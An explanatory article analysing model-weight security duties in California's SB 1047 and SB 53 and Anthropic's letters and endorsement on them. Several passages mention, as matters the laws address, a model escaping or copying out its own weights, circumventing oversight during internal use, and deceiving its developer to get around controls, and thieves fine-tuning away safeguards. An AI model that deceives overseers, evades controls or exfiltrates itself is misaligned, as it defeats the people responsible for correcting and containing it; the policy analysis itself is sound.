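# Anthropic's Positions on Model-Weight Security in California's SB 1047 and SB 53

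## Model weights and the security duties in SB 1047

Model-weight security is the protection of a trained AI model's parameters against theft, leaks and tampering. Two California bills address it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable and expensive models. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to protect such models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a description of their practices and follow it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a public position on both bills. Its first letter on SB 1047 addressed the text of July 3, 2024, which differed in several ways from the drafts the Senate debated that spring.

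### What a thief gets

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A finished model is a set of files containing those numbers, plus code to run them. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without involving its developer or paying for its training. Security specialists call unauthorized copying of these files exfiltration.

Some of a developer's safeguards are separate from the model weights, such as filters on what users send and receive, logs that staff can review, and the power to close an account. These don't apply to a stolen copy. Developers also train safeguards into the weights themselves, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with weapons. A stolen copy includes these, but the thief can train them away. SB 1047 covered such changes in its definition of "post-training modification," which included removing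 safeguards against misuse.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) observed in its June analysis of the bill that people who can easily access a model's parameters can easily alter them. The committee was writing about openly released models, but the same is true of stolen ones. It cited OpenAI's report that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning (further training on new data) with 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Removing every safeguard may take more fine-tuning data, but the gap is so large that the cost of retraining would do little to stop a thief.

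Developers had made voluntary promises about weight theft before SB 1047. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), or RSP, took effect on September 19, 2023 and addressed catastrophic risks, such as those involving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter precautions at each level. For the third level, according to *ASL 3*, an unsigned summary, security had to be strong enough to deter non-state attackers and to make theft significantly costly for a state, though not to prevent a state from succeeding.

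Other companies followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that its first edition, in August 2024, covered three such policies. In each, the developer committed to securing the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies had agreed to publish such policies. But a company can change its own policy, and Anthropic's version history for the RSP (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. SB 1047 would have backed these commitments with a legal duty.

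### Which models the bill covered

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Two Assembly committees then revised it. The privacy committee approved one version 8 to 0 on June 18, and the Judiciary Committee approved another 9 to 1 on July 2, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), a log of the bill's roll calls. The second vote produced the July 3 text.

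The developer's duties applied only to a "covered model." The April 16 draft defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or with enough computing power to be expected to perform about as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The June 5 draft dropped the performance test and required that the computing power also cost more than $100 million. The July 3 text kept both conditions and had the developer reasonably assess the cost using average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

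The privacy committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the computing power set by the 10^26 threshold, so the bill was aimed at models not yet built. The bill would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, which from 2027 could have adjusted the computing-power thresholds but not the $100 million floor.

In June, the privacy committee broadened the security duties by removing the "limited duty exemption." Under earlier drafts, a developer could claim this exemption by determining that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, and the cybersecurity duty did not apply to exempt models. The committee pointed out that developers had to make this determination before training, when there was no model to assess.

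### The cybersecurity duty

Before first training a covered model, a developer had to implement "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections." The defenses therefore had to be in place before there were any weights to steal.

The April draft required protections to prevent unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. It specifically listed theft, misappropriation and malicious use of the weights, and their "inadvertent release or escape" from the developer's custody. The June 5 draft kept this list, but the privacy committee's June 18 text removed it, and the July 3 text did not restore it. Section 22603(a)(1) still required protections to prevent unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe post-training modifications. These had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors."

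The deletion probably changed very little for theft by an outsider, who can hardly copy weights without unauthorized access. The bill also defined an advanced persistent threat as a skilled and well-resourced adversary that typically infiltrates an organization's systems to exfiltrate information or sabotage the organization. That definition fits a state hacking group seeking a model's weights fairly well. The remaining wording covers accidents less clearly. An employee who publishes the weights by mistake had permission to handle them, and language written with intruders in mind doesn't easily fit a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems. The committee's analysis explained its larger amendments one at a time but gave no separate reason for this one.

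The July text set no particular level of security. The April draft had required developers to implement all "covered guidance," which included relevant federal and state guidance and industry best practices. The July text only required them to consider guidance from the Frontier Model Division, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other reputable standard-setters. The developer would have judged first whether its defenses were "appropriate," and others could have disputed that judgment later. The developer would have had to re-evaluate its protections every year, and a senior officer would have had to certify compliance annually under penalty of perjury. From 2028, an outside auditor would also have checked compliance. The enrolled text, which both houses of the California Legislature passed in August, added the word "reasonable" to the requirement for protections.

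### Full shutdown

The second duty was to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), analyzing the March version of the bill, called this a "kill switch." What the duty covered depended on the definition of "full shutdown," which lawmakers rewrote twice in June.

| Text | What had to stop | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | The covered model, with all copies and derivative models | Any computer or storage device in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
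| June 5 | The same | Only devices held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator; an exception for models under non-negotiated, non-discretionary licenses |
| July 3 | Any of: training, the covered model, "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer" | Developer control, for derivatives only |

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, prompted the rewriting. A developer can switch off its own servers but cannot stop a copy running on someone else's machine. Read literally, the April definition required a capability that no developer of an open-weight model could have. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that supporters of open-source AI worried that only closed models could comply. The June 5 exception was an attempt to address that concern. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed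 the bill, called the exception hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient."

The privacy committee then replaced the definition with the three-part one that was still in the bill in July. The committee explained in its analysis that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself. The new definition no longer covered derivatives outside the developer's control. The committee told the open-source community that the models it downloads "will not contain an immutable kill switch."

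The analysis did not discuss how the same change applied to stolen weights. The July text counted "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative. A stolen copy was therefore a derivative that the developer did not control, and it fell outside the shutdown duty just as a downloaded open-weight copy did. In practice, the bill could hardly have done otherwise, but this meant that the shutdown capability offered no protection after a theft, so protection depended entirely on preventing one.

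The July wording was also loose in two places. It applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, and it defined a shutdown as stopping "any" of the three items, so a developer might have argued that being able to halt training alone was enough. The enrolled text fixed both by requiring that "all" three stop and by applying the developer-control condition to the covered model as well.

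### Shutdown by computing clusters

Section 22604 imposed a separate shutdown duty on companies that rent out computing power. The bill defined a "computing cluster" as a set of machines linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, usable for training AI, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of the minimum size, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

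When a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the operator needed written policies for identifying the customer, recording the means of payment, assessing whether the customer meant to train a covered model, and keeping records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to shut the customer down. The April draft required a full shutdown capability "in the event of an emergency" but did not specify what had to be shut down. The July 3 text removed the emergency condition and applied the requirement to any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control.

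The shutdown provision in section 22604 was the only one that could have applied to a stolen copy, because it depended on the customer's control of a model, not the developer's. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a thief who only wanted to use the weights might never have rented enough to trigger the section, and a government with its own data centers would not have needed to rent.

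### Reporting theft within 72 hours

The words that the privacy committee struck from the cybersecurity duty remained in the reporting duty. Section 22602(c)(2) of the July text included the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a covered model's weights among "artificial intelligence safety incidents." Section 22603(g) required the developer to report an incident to the Frontier Model Division within 72 hours of learning that it had happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had. The Division would publish the reports in anonymized form.

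The bill still covered accidental releases and escapes, at least as reportable events, but the threshold for reporting had risen. Under the April and June 5 drafts, any theft of a non-exempt model's weights was an incident. From June 18, an event counted as one only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm." Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A developer whose weights had just leaked would have had three days to decide whether the leak met that test, perhaps without knowing who had the copy. A cautious company would presumably have reported it anyway.

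### The safety and security protocol

Every developer of a covered model also had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), its plan for managing the model's risks from training onward. Two required parts of the SSP bear directly on weights: a detailed description of how the developer would fulfill its obligations under the bill, including the cybersecurity duty, and a description of "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown." In the April draft, the SSP had to describe the conditions that would *require* a full shutdown. Under either wording, the developer chose the conditions.

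The developer had to implement its SSP as written, make senior staff responsible for compliance, and state the requirements specifically enough for a third party to tell whether the company had met them. It had to give the Frontier Model Division a copy of the SSP and send any revision within ten business days. The July text did not require the developer to make the SSP public. The SSP's quality also mattered, because the Division was to draft model jury instructions that took into account whether an SSP was inferior, comparable or superior to those of similar developers.

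### What the Attorney General could ask for

Failing to meet any requirement of section 22603 was unlawful, and section 22606 let the Attorney General sue over it. Section 22606 did not require a theft or disaster to happen first, so the state could have sued a developer for poor defenses alone. Anthropic would object to this pre-harm enforcement in its July letter. The bill also protected employees who told the Attorney General that their company was out of compliance.

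For violations from January 1, 2026 onward, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages and attorney's fees.

The July text allowed injunctions, including orders to modify the model, shut it down fully, or delete it along with "any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer." A court could grant an injunction only if the model had caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or if it posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The same condition would have applied to an order to repair weak security, unless a court used its residual power to grant "any other relief" it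 thought appropriate. Before any harm or imminent threat, the state's main remedy was therefore monetary.

The deletion remedy had been in the bill since the spring. The April draft provided for "deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model" in response to harm or an imminent risk. The June 5 draft narrowed "harm" to specific kinds and barred deletion orders for violations before 2026. By July 3, the remedy no longer mentioned weights separately, which changed little because deleting a model means deleting its weights. The bar for violations before 2026 then covered only civil penalties, not deletion orders.

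Deletion was a poor response to theft in any case, because a court could order the developer to delete only the copies it held. After an exfiltration, such an order would have destroyed the legitimate copy and left the stolen one running. Anthropic later proposed that the developer instead keep a minimal number of copies under high security.

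## Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047, July and August 2024

Anthropic sent its first letter on July 23, 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where the bill went next. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed it. Anthropic (2024) declined to support the July 3 text but committed to supporting the bill if legislators made all the changes it proposed. If they made only some, the company said it "may or may not" support the result.

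### The case for deterrence

Anthropic agreed with the bill's supporters that AI systems would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm, either through misuse, as in cyberattacks or bioweapons production, or by acting destructively on their own. It also doubted that private companies had adequate incentives to manage these risks.

Anthropic objected to the method in the July text, which required a safety and security protocol that met certain standards and let the state sue over shortcomings before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, but best practices in AI safety were still being worked out through original research. As evidence, it said that its senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that applying the policy to a first product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. It saw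 a substantial risk that a state agency would be wrong about which precautions worked.

Anthropic proposed that any company that spent more than $100 million training a model be required to write and publish a safety and security protocol (SSP), with the contents left to the company. Before a catastrophe, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, the state would mainly enforce honesty. After one, a court would consider the SSP's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care," the usual standard in negligence law. If the SSP fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had partly caused it.

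Anthropic defended shared liability by comparing AI with laptops. Courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on its machine, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent that. Anthropic argued that an AI developer can do more because it can train a model to avoid destructive behavior. This reasoning applies better to a customer who misuses a model through the developer's own service than to someone who steals the model and can train it to stop refusing. The developer's best chance of preventing misuse by a thief is to stop the thief from copying the model. Anthropic's principle that developers have a duty to take reasonable measures against catastrophic uses would cover preventing theft too, but the company did not say so.

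### What deterrence meant for weight security

Anthropic did not mention the cybersecurity clause or the developer's duty to build a shutdown capability in its seven-page letter, so any account of how its proposals would have affected these duties is an inference.

The enforcement changes would have had the largest effect. Anthropic's detailed list of changes asked that the state be able to act before harm only if a developer failed to develop, publish or implement an SSP, made materially false statements about one, or created an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. Weak security would not necessarily meet any of these conditions. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty from a developer just for keeping its weights on poorly protected servers. Under Anthropic's version, the Attorney General would also have had to show that the developer had broken its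 own SSP or that the exposure was an imminent, catastrophic risk. Because liability would have depended partly on what the SSP promised, a developer that fell short of strong commitments would have been easier to sue than one that had promised little.

Anthropic answered that a poor SSP would expose the company to liability in court later. But the threat of liability does less to prevent theft than to prevent most other failures. Years might pass between the theft and an attack, and investigators would have to trace the attack to the stolen copy, which the thief would want to hide. If no catastrophe followed, the developer would owe nothing under Anthropic's liability rule. Developers have a commercial reason to guard files that cost more than $100 million to produce, but that reason reflects only what they would lose themselves, and the public could lose far more.

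The argument that best practices were immature was also weaker for security than for testing. Organizations had long controlled who could copy a file, but testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon was still new in 2024. Anthropic's own proposal on deletion referred to best practices for storing weights as if they already existed. Stopping a determined state was harder, and Anthropic's RSP did not promise to do so at its third safety level.

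Anthropic also wanted to limit the whistleblower section to false statements about an SSP and failures to comply with it. It worried that broader language would encourage employees to leak intellectual property over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk. With this change, the bill would have protected an engineer who thought the weights were badly guarded only if the weakness violated the SSP. Existing protections in California's Labor Code would have remained.

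### Deletion, incident reports and computing clusters

Anthropic's list of minor changes contains the only passage in either letter about how to protect weights. Anthropic proposed replacing court-ordered deletion of a model with "full securing," which meant deleting every copy of the weights except "a minimal number stored to a high security standard consistent with best practices." It called deleting a model an extreme remedy that could destroy an asset built with enormous time and resources.

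Full securing would have made theft harder, because fewer copies would give a thief fewer targets. It would probably also have taken the model out of service, because a developer with many users runs many copies at once. Unlike deletion, it would have been reversible, which would appeal to the developer but not to anyone who thought the model too dangerous to exist. Neither measure would have affected copies that had already been stolen. Anthropic did not specify how many copies a developer could keep or who would judge whether their storage met the standard. Anthropic asked for an outside standard of weight security only for full securing, so the standard would have applied only after a court intervened.

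Anthropic also asked for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, and SB 53 later adopted the 15-day deadline. Anthropic said its experience deploying models suggested that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people responding to an incident more than it would help. The bill counted the theft of weights as a safety incident, but Anthropic did not discuss theft separately. The case for quick reporting is stronger for theft, because a thief can use a model or pass it on as soon as the copying ends, and a two-week delay leaves officials less time to warn likely targets. However, a company may not know what the intruder took after only three days of investigation.

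Anthropic's third request was to remove section 22604, on computing clusters. It described the section only as a "know-your-customer" rule, which requires operators to identify customers and check their intentions. It argued that the section duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with developer safety. But section 22604 also required cluster operators to be able to shut down models under a customer's control. Removing it would have eliminated the bill's only shutdown power that could have applied to a stolen copy of a model. Anthropic did not mention this consequence, and its duplication argument addressed only the collection of customer data.

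### The August amendments

Senator Wiener accepted many amendments as the bill left the Appropriations Committee in mid-August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended versions August 19 and August 22. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), included some of what Anthropic wanted.

| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly: penalties required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions did not |
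| Make SSP quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Yes, as one of four considerations |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Have developers publish a redacted SSP | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Replace deletion with full securing | The text named neither |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | No: still 72 hours, with reports going to the Attorney General |
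| Remove section 22604 | No: the cluster operators' shutdown duty stayed too |
| Limit whistleblower protection to SSP matters | No, though contractors' duties became lighter |

The developer's security and shutdown duties both survived, but the August 19 version required the protections to be "reasonable" as well as appropriate to the risks, a word the July 3 text did not include. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* quoted the clause with "reasonable" from a copy of the bill that still showed the deleted references to the Frontier Model Division. That copy must have been the August 19 version, the first one without the Division.

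Anthropic had not asked for the word. It probably came with a wider change to the bill, which now required "reasonable care" from developers instead of "reasonable assurance." Nathan Calvin described that change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. For weight security the difference was likely small, since "appropriate" already left room for judgment, though a company that had taken sensible precautions and still lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service would have had a somewhat clearer defense.

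The enrolled text still did not require any particular defenses. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explainer on the amended bill, describes the clause as a duty to prevent model theft and misuse, and says developers could choose how to achieve adequate cybersecurity. Anthropic's complaint about prescriptive rules therefore never applied much to this part of the bill.

Publishing SSPs could have weakened security, because a detailed account of a company's defenses would help an attacker. The enrolled text let developers redact whatever was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The Attorney General could request the unredacted version, which was exempt from public records requests. Independent audits would have begun in 2026, two years earlier than in the July text. Auditors would have checked compliance with all of section 22603,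 including the cybersecurity clause.

### Fines after harm, injunctions before it

The July text let the Attorney General seek a penalty for any violation of the developer's duties, but an injunction only after harm or an imminent threat. The enrolled text roughly reversed this, limiting penalties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or "theft or misappropriation of property," or that constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalties stayed the same.

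The bill itself no longer set any conditions on injunctions. Calvin pointed out that existing California law allows them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which he called a high bar. This may have been a good trade for weight security. The state could no longer fine a company merely for leaving its weights exposed, but it could ask a court to order the company to fix its security. Since nobody can recall stolen weights, the state could plausibly have argued that the injury was irreparable.

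The bill no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies, but a court could still have ordered either one under its power to grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate. It could also have ordered something like full securing, Anthropic's alternative to deletion, which the bill did not name.

The phrase "theft or misappropriation of property" might also have covered the theft of weights. Under the enrolled text, the penalty depended on what the violation had caused, and poor security can cause a theft. If weights count as property, the state could have penalized a developer whose security failure led to their theft, without waiting for the catastrophe that Anthropic wanted to make the trigger for liability. The drafters may, however, have been thinking only of thefts that someone commits with a model's help.

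### The letter to Governor Newsom

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom on August 21, the day before the final amendments. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill." It believed the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain, and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

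In the letter, Anthropic listed three benefits of the bill. Companies would have to adopt SSPs and be honest about them, clearer liability would deter harm, and developers would have more reason to invest in the science of reducing AI risk. Anthropic did not list the cybersecurity duty among the benefits or the concerns, and the letter does not contain the word "weights".

Some of Anthropic's remaining concerns touched on security indirectly. Audits would measure compliance with every requirement in section 22603, and the Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors. Anthropic's best understanding was that this would not lead to unnecessary pre-harm enforcement, but it found the language ambiguous. It thought the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before harm was much narrower than the July enforcement scheme but still "a vector for overreach." The state would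 have used that power to get weak security fixed before a theft. Anthropic also repeated its objections to the 72-hour deadline, the know-your-customer rules and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. It expected all of these burdens to be manageable if the executive branch applied the law judiciously.

Anthropic was more open to binding rules in August than its July proposals suggested. It wrote that prescriptive regulation could gradually make more sense as the industry matured and best practices became better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. It also acknowledged that transparency alone might let companies announce "very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. To address this, it suggested stronger liability, private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes, and regulation through insurance.

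### Whether the changes weakened prevention

Mowshowitz supported the bill and credited Anthropic with many of the August amendments. He considered some of them clear improvements, such as removing a section on uniform pricing for computing power. He wrote that others weakened the bill's protections somewhat to meet objections. Given how large the harms could be, he found it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines for cases where major harm had already happened or was imminent. He acknowledged that injunctions were still available before then, but thought they would be hard to get.

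He also disagreed with Anthropic on two requests that the Legislature rejected. He said 72 hours was already the standard deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and that safety incidents were similar. He also argued that the federal requirements section 22604 supposedly duplicated depended on an executive order by President Biden that had about an even chance of disappearing within months.

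Anthropic replied in both letters that developers knew more than regulators about which precautions worked, and that rigid rules could lock in bad precautions. It also warned Newsom that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the effort to regulate catastrophic risk. These are serious reasons not to write a detailed security standard into a 2024 statute, but weaker reasons to rule out penalties under a flexible standard. The July text called only for "appropriate" protections.

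Mowshowitz's reading of existing law also supports the critics. He observed that a negligent developer would already face lawsuits after a disaster, so the bill's main novelty was what it required beforehand. Anthropic itself had described the bill as mostly strengthening and clarifying existing tort law. If so, relying on liability after the fact would have added least in cases like the loss of model weights, where prevention matters most because nobody can recover them. Mowshowitz still judged the amended bill the best light-touch version anyone was likely to get.

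### The veto

The California Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). None of its security duties took effect.

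## SB 53 and Anthropic's endorsement in September 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group to advise him on a better law. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The report promoted a "trust, but verify" approach, in which developers disclose how they manage risk and outsiders can check those disclosures.

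Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a much smaller bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the March version would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and provided for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, after the working group had reported.

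The July 8 draft would already have required large developers to describe "in specific detail" their cybersecurity practices and how they secured unreleased weights, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In a letter quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's supporters argued that the cybersecurity requirement directly mirrored a recommendation of the working group. On July 16 the Assembly committee proposed annual outside audits starting in 2030. It also wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, though the bill would not have required them to be able to.

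Neither addition reached the final text. The bill changed heavily on September 5. At a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode, said the changes followed negotiations with the Governor's administration and other stakeholders. According to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments since July had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made some kinds of incident count only if they caused harm.

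Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, the Monday after these amendments. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on September 12, the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on September 29, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### What the weights clause covers

Section 22757.12(a) requires a "large frontier developer" to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The duty applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counted five Bay Area companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

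The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists the seventh as "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties."

The word "unreleased" excludes weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. It should still cover the weights behind a commercial product like Claude, which customers use through a company's servers without receiving the files. The law defines "model weight" as its own term, so "unreleased" most naturally describes the weights rather than the model, and the law uses a different word, "deploy," for making a model available to third parties. Treating a model on sale as released would also exclude almost every model that earns its developer money.

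SB 1047 required defenses before training began, but an SB 53 framework applies to the developer's "frontier models," which the law defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A partly trained copy stolen before the run reached that figure might therefore fall outside the framework. A company would probably protect partly trained and finished weights with the same systems.

"Transfer" covers exfiltration, whether over a network or on a physical drive. "Modification" covers tampering with weights that stay on the developer's systems, for instance by retraining a model to follow a hidden instruction. SB 1047 also addressed unauthorized access and misuse, which this clause does not mention. An intruder who ran the model on the developer's own machines, without changing or moving the files, would have neither transferred nor modified the weights. The Assembly committee's September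 analysis paraphrased the clause as covering "unauthorized access or modification," which doesn't quite match the law's wording. The gap may matter little, since the usual way to stop people from copying a file is to control who can open it.

The phrase "internal or external parties" improves on SB 1047, whose language about unauthorized access fit poorly with an employee who already had permission to handle the weights. Under SB 53, an employee's permission to open the files does not include permission to send them elsewhere, so a framework has to address insiders too. But SB 53 drops SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats, and a framework can satisfy the clause without discussing state hackers. The word "party" also fits awkwardly with a model that copies itself out. The tenth subject comes closer to that case, because it requires the developer to address the risk of a model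 circumventing oversight while the company uses it internally.

### How the state can enforce a framework

The clause does not require a specific level of security. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A framework that honestly described modest defenses would therefore seem lawful.

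The law requires developers to comply with their own written frameworks. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from a large developer that doesn't. The same penalty applies to failing to publish a compliant framework, failing to report an incident, or making a materially false or misleading statement that the law prohibits. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a security lapse that lasted a year might be one violation or many.

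How much this helps secure weights depends on how specific the developer's framework is. If a framework promises that no one can copy weights without a second employee's approval, the Attorney General can check whether staff followed the rule. A promise to use "appropriate access controls" is much harder to check. The developer can also change its promises. It must publish any material modification and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

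Developers may also redact the published framework where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. As a result, the public may learn the least about weight security from the most detailed frameworks. San Francisco Public Press pointed out that SB 53 gives the state no authority to review the redactions, whereas SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the full text on request. Developers presumably must also comply with the promises they redact, though the Attorney General might not know those promises exist.

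Employees could fill some of that gap by reporting violations. The law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken it, which would include ignoring its own framework. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection. As the Assembly committee noted, that leaves out outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it), who may be the first to find that a company's defenses are weaker than it has described.

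The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations had the opposite worry. They argued that developers should not have to disclose or explain sensitive information at all, and warned that the confidential risk summaries SB 53 requires developers to send to the state's Office of Emergency Services could attract criminals and foreign adversaries. They also considered a $1 million penalty too high for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have 60 days to fix a violation before being penalized.

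### When a developer must report a theft

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, the deadline Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury."

The September 5 amendments added the injury condition for model weights, according to San Francisco Public Press. Under the July 8 draft, any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration of the weights was reportable, regardless of the consequences. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025), describing the July proposal, used the theft of sensitive technical details as its example of an incident. The July draft did require harm for a developer's loss of control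 over a model, which had to cause death, injury, or damage to rights in money or property. The new condition for weights was stricter than that test because financial damage alone did not meet it.

As a result, the 15 days run from the discovery of an incident that has already injured someone. A company that learned of a theft in March and of a resulting injury in November would not have to report anything under this provision until November. The law also gives developers 24 hours to alert the authorities when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, however, that rule doesn't cover a theft that only threatens to injure people, because such a theft is not yet a critical safety incident.

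Two other parts of the definition might cover some thefts. Harm from a catastrophic risk is reportable even without injuries, so a developer would have to report if a stolen model carried out an autonomous cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Oddly, if nobody was hurt, a developer could have to report a model that tricked it and copied out its own weights, but not a foreign intelligence service that copied the same weights.

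The whistleblower section, in the Labor Code, defines a critical safety incident more broadly and includes incidents involving model weights that cause damage to or loss of property. But that definition only helps determine which employees the section protects and doesn't extend the developer's duty to report.

The narrowing drew criticism. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, told San Francisco Public Press that California's bill fell short on this point and that exfiltration should be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities and for the public." A warning is much less useful if it comes only after people are injured. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have required a report once there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of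 critical harm.

It is unclear who asked for the injury condition. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the newspaper that Anthropic had provided technical assistance on the bill and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group. Wiener's office told the paper it could not say who had been involved in individual edits. Nothing in this reporting links Anthropic to the change.

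### Anthropic's reasons for endorsing the bill

In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said that it would prefer federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws, but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington." It gave two main reasons for supporting SB 53.

Anthropic liked that SB 53 applied the working group's advice through disclosure rather than what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." Dario Amodei made a similar point to the public broadcaster KQED the same day. He said Anthropic had seen "a good idea at the heart" of SB 1047 but feared that its precise tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. His comment was about model testing, not SB 1047's more flexible security clause.

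The other reason was competition. Anthropic said that it and several rivals already published safety policies, but that as models became more powerful, companies might feel growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. It said a legal requirement would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional." This argument applies to weight security, which costs money and slows down researchers who need access to the models. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to abandon its security promises quietly. But because the law levels only disclosure, two companies can comply equally well while spending very different amounts on protection.

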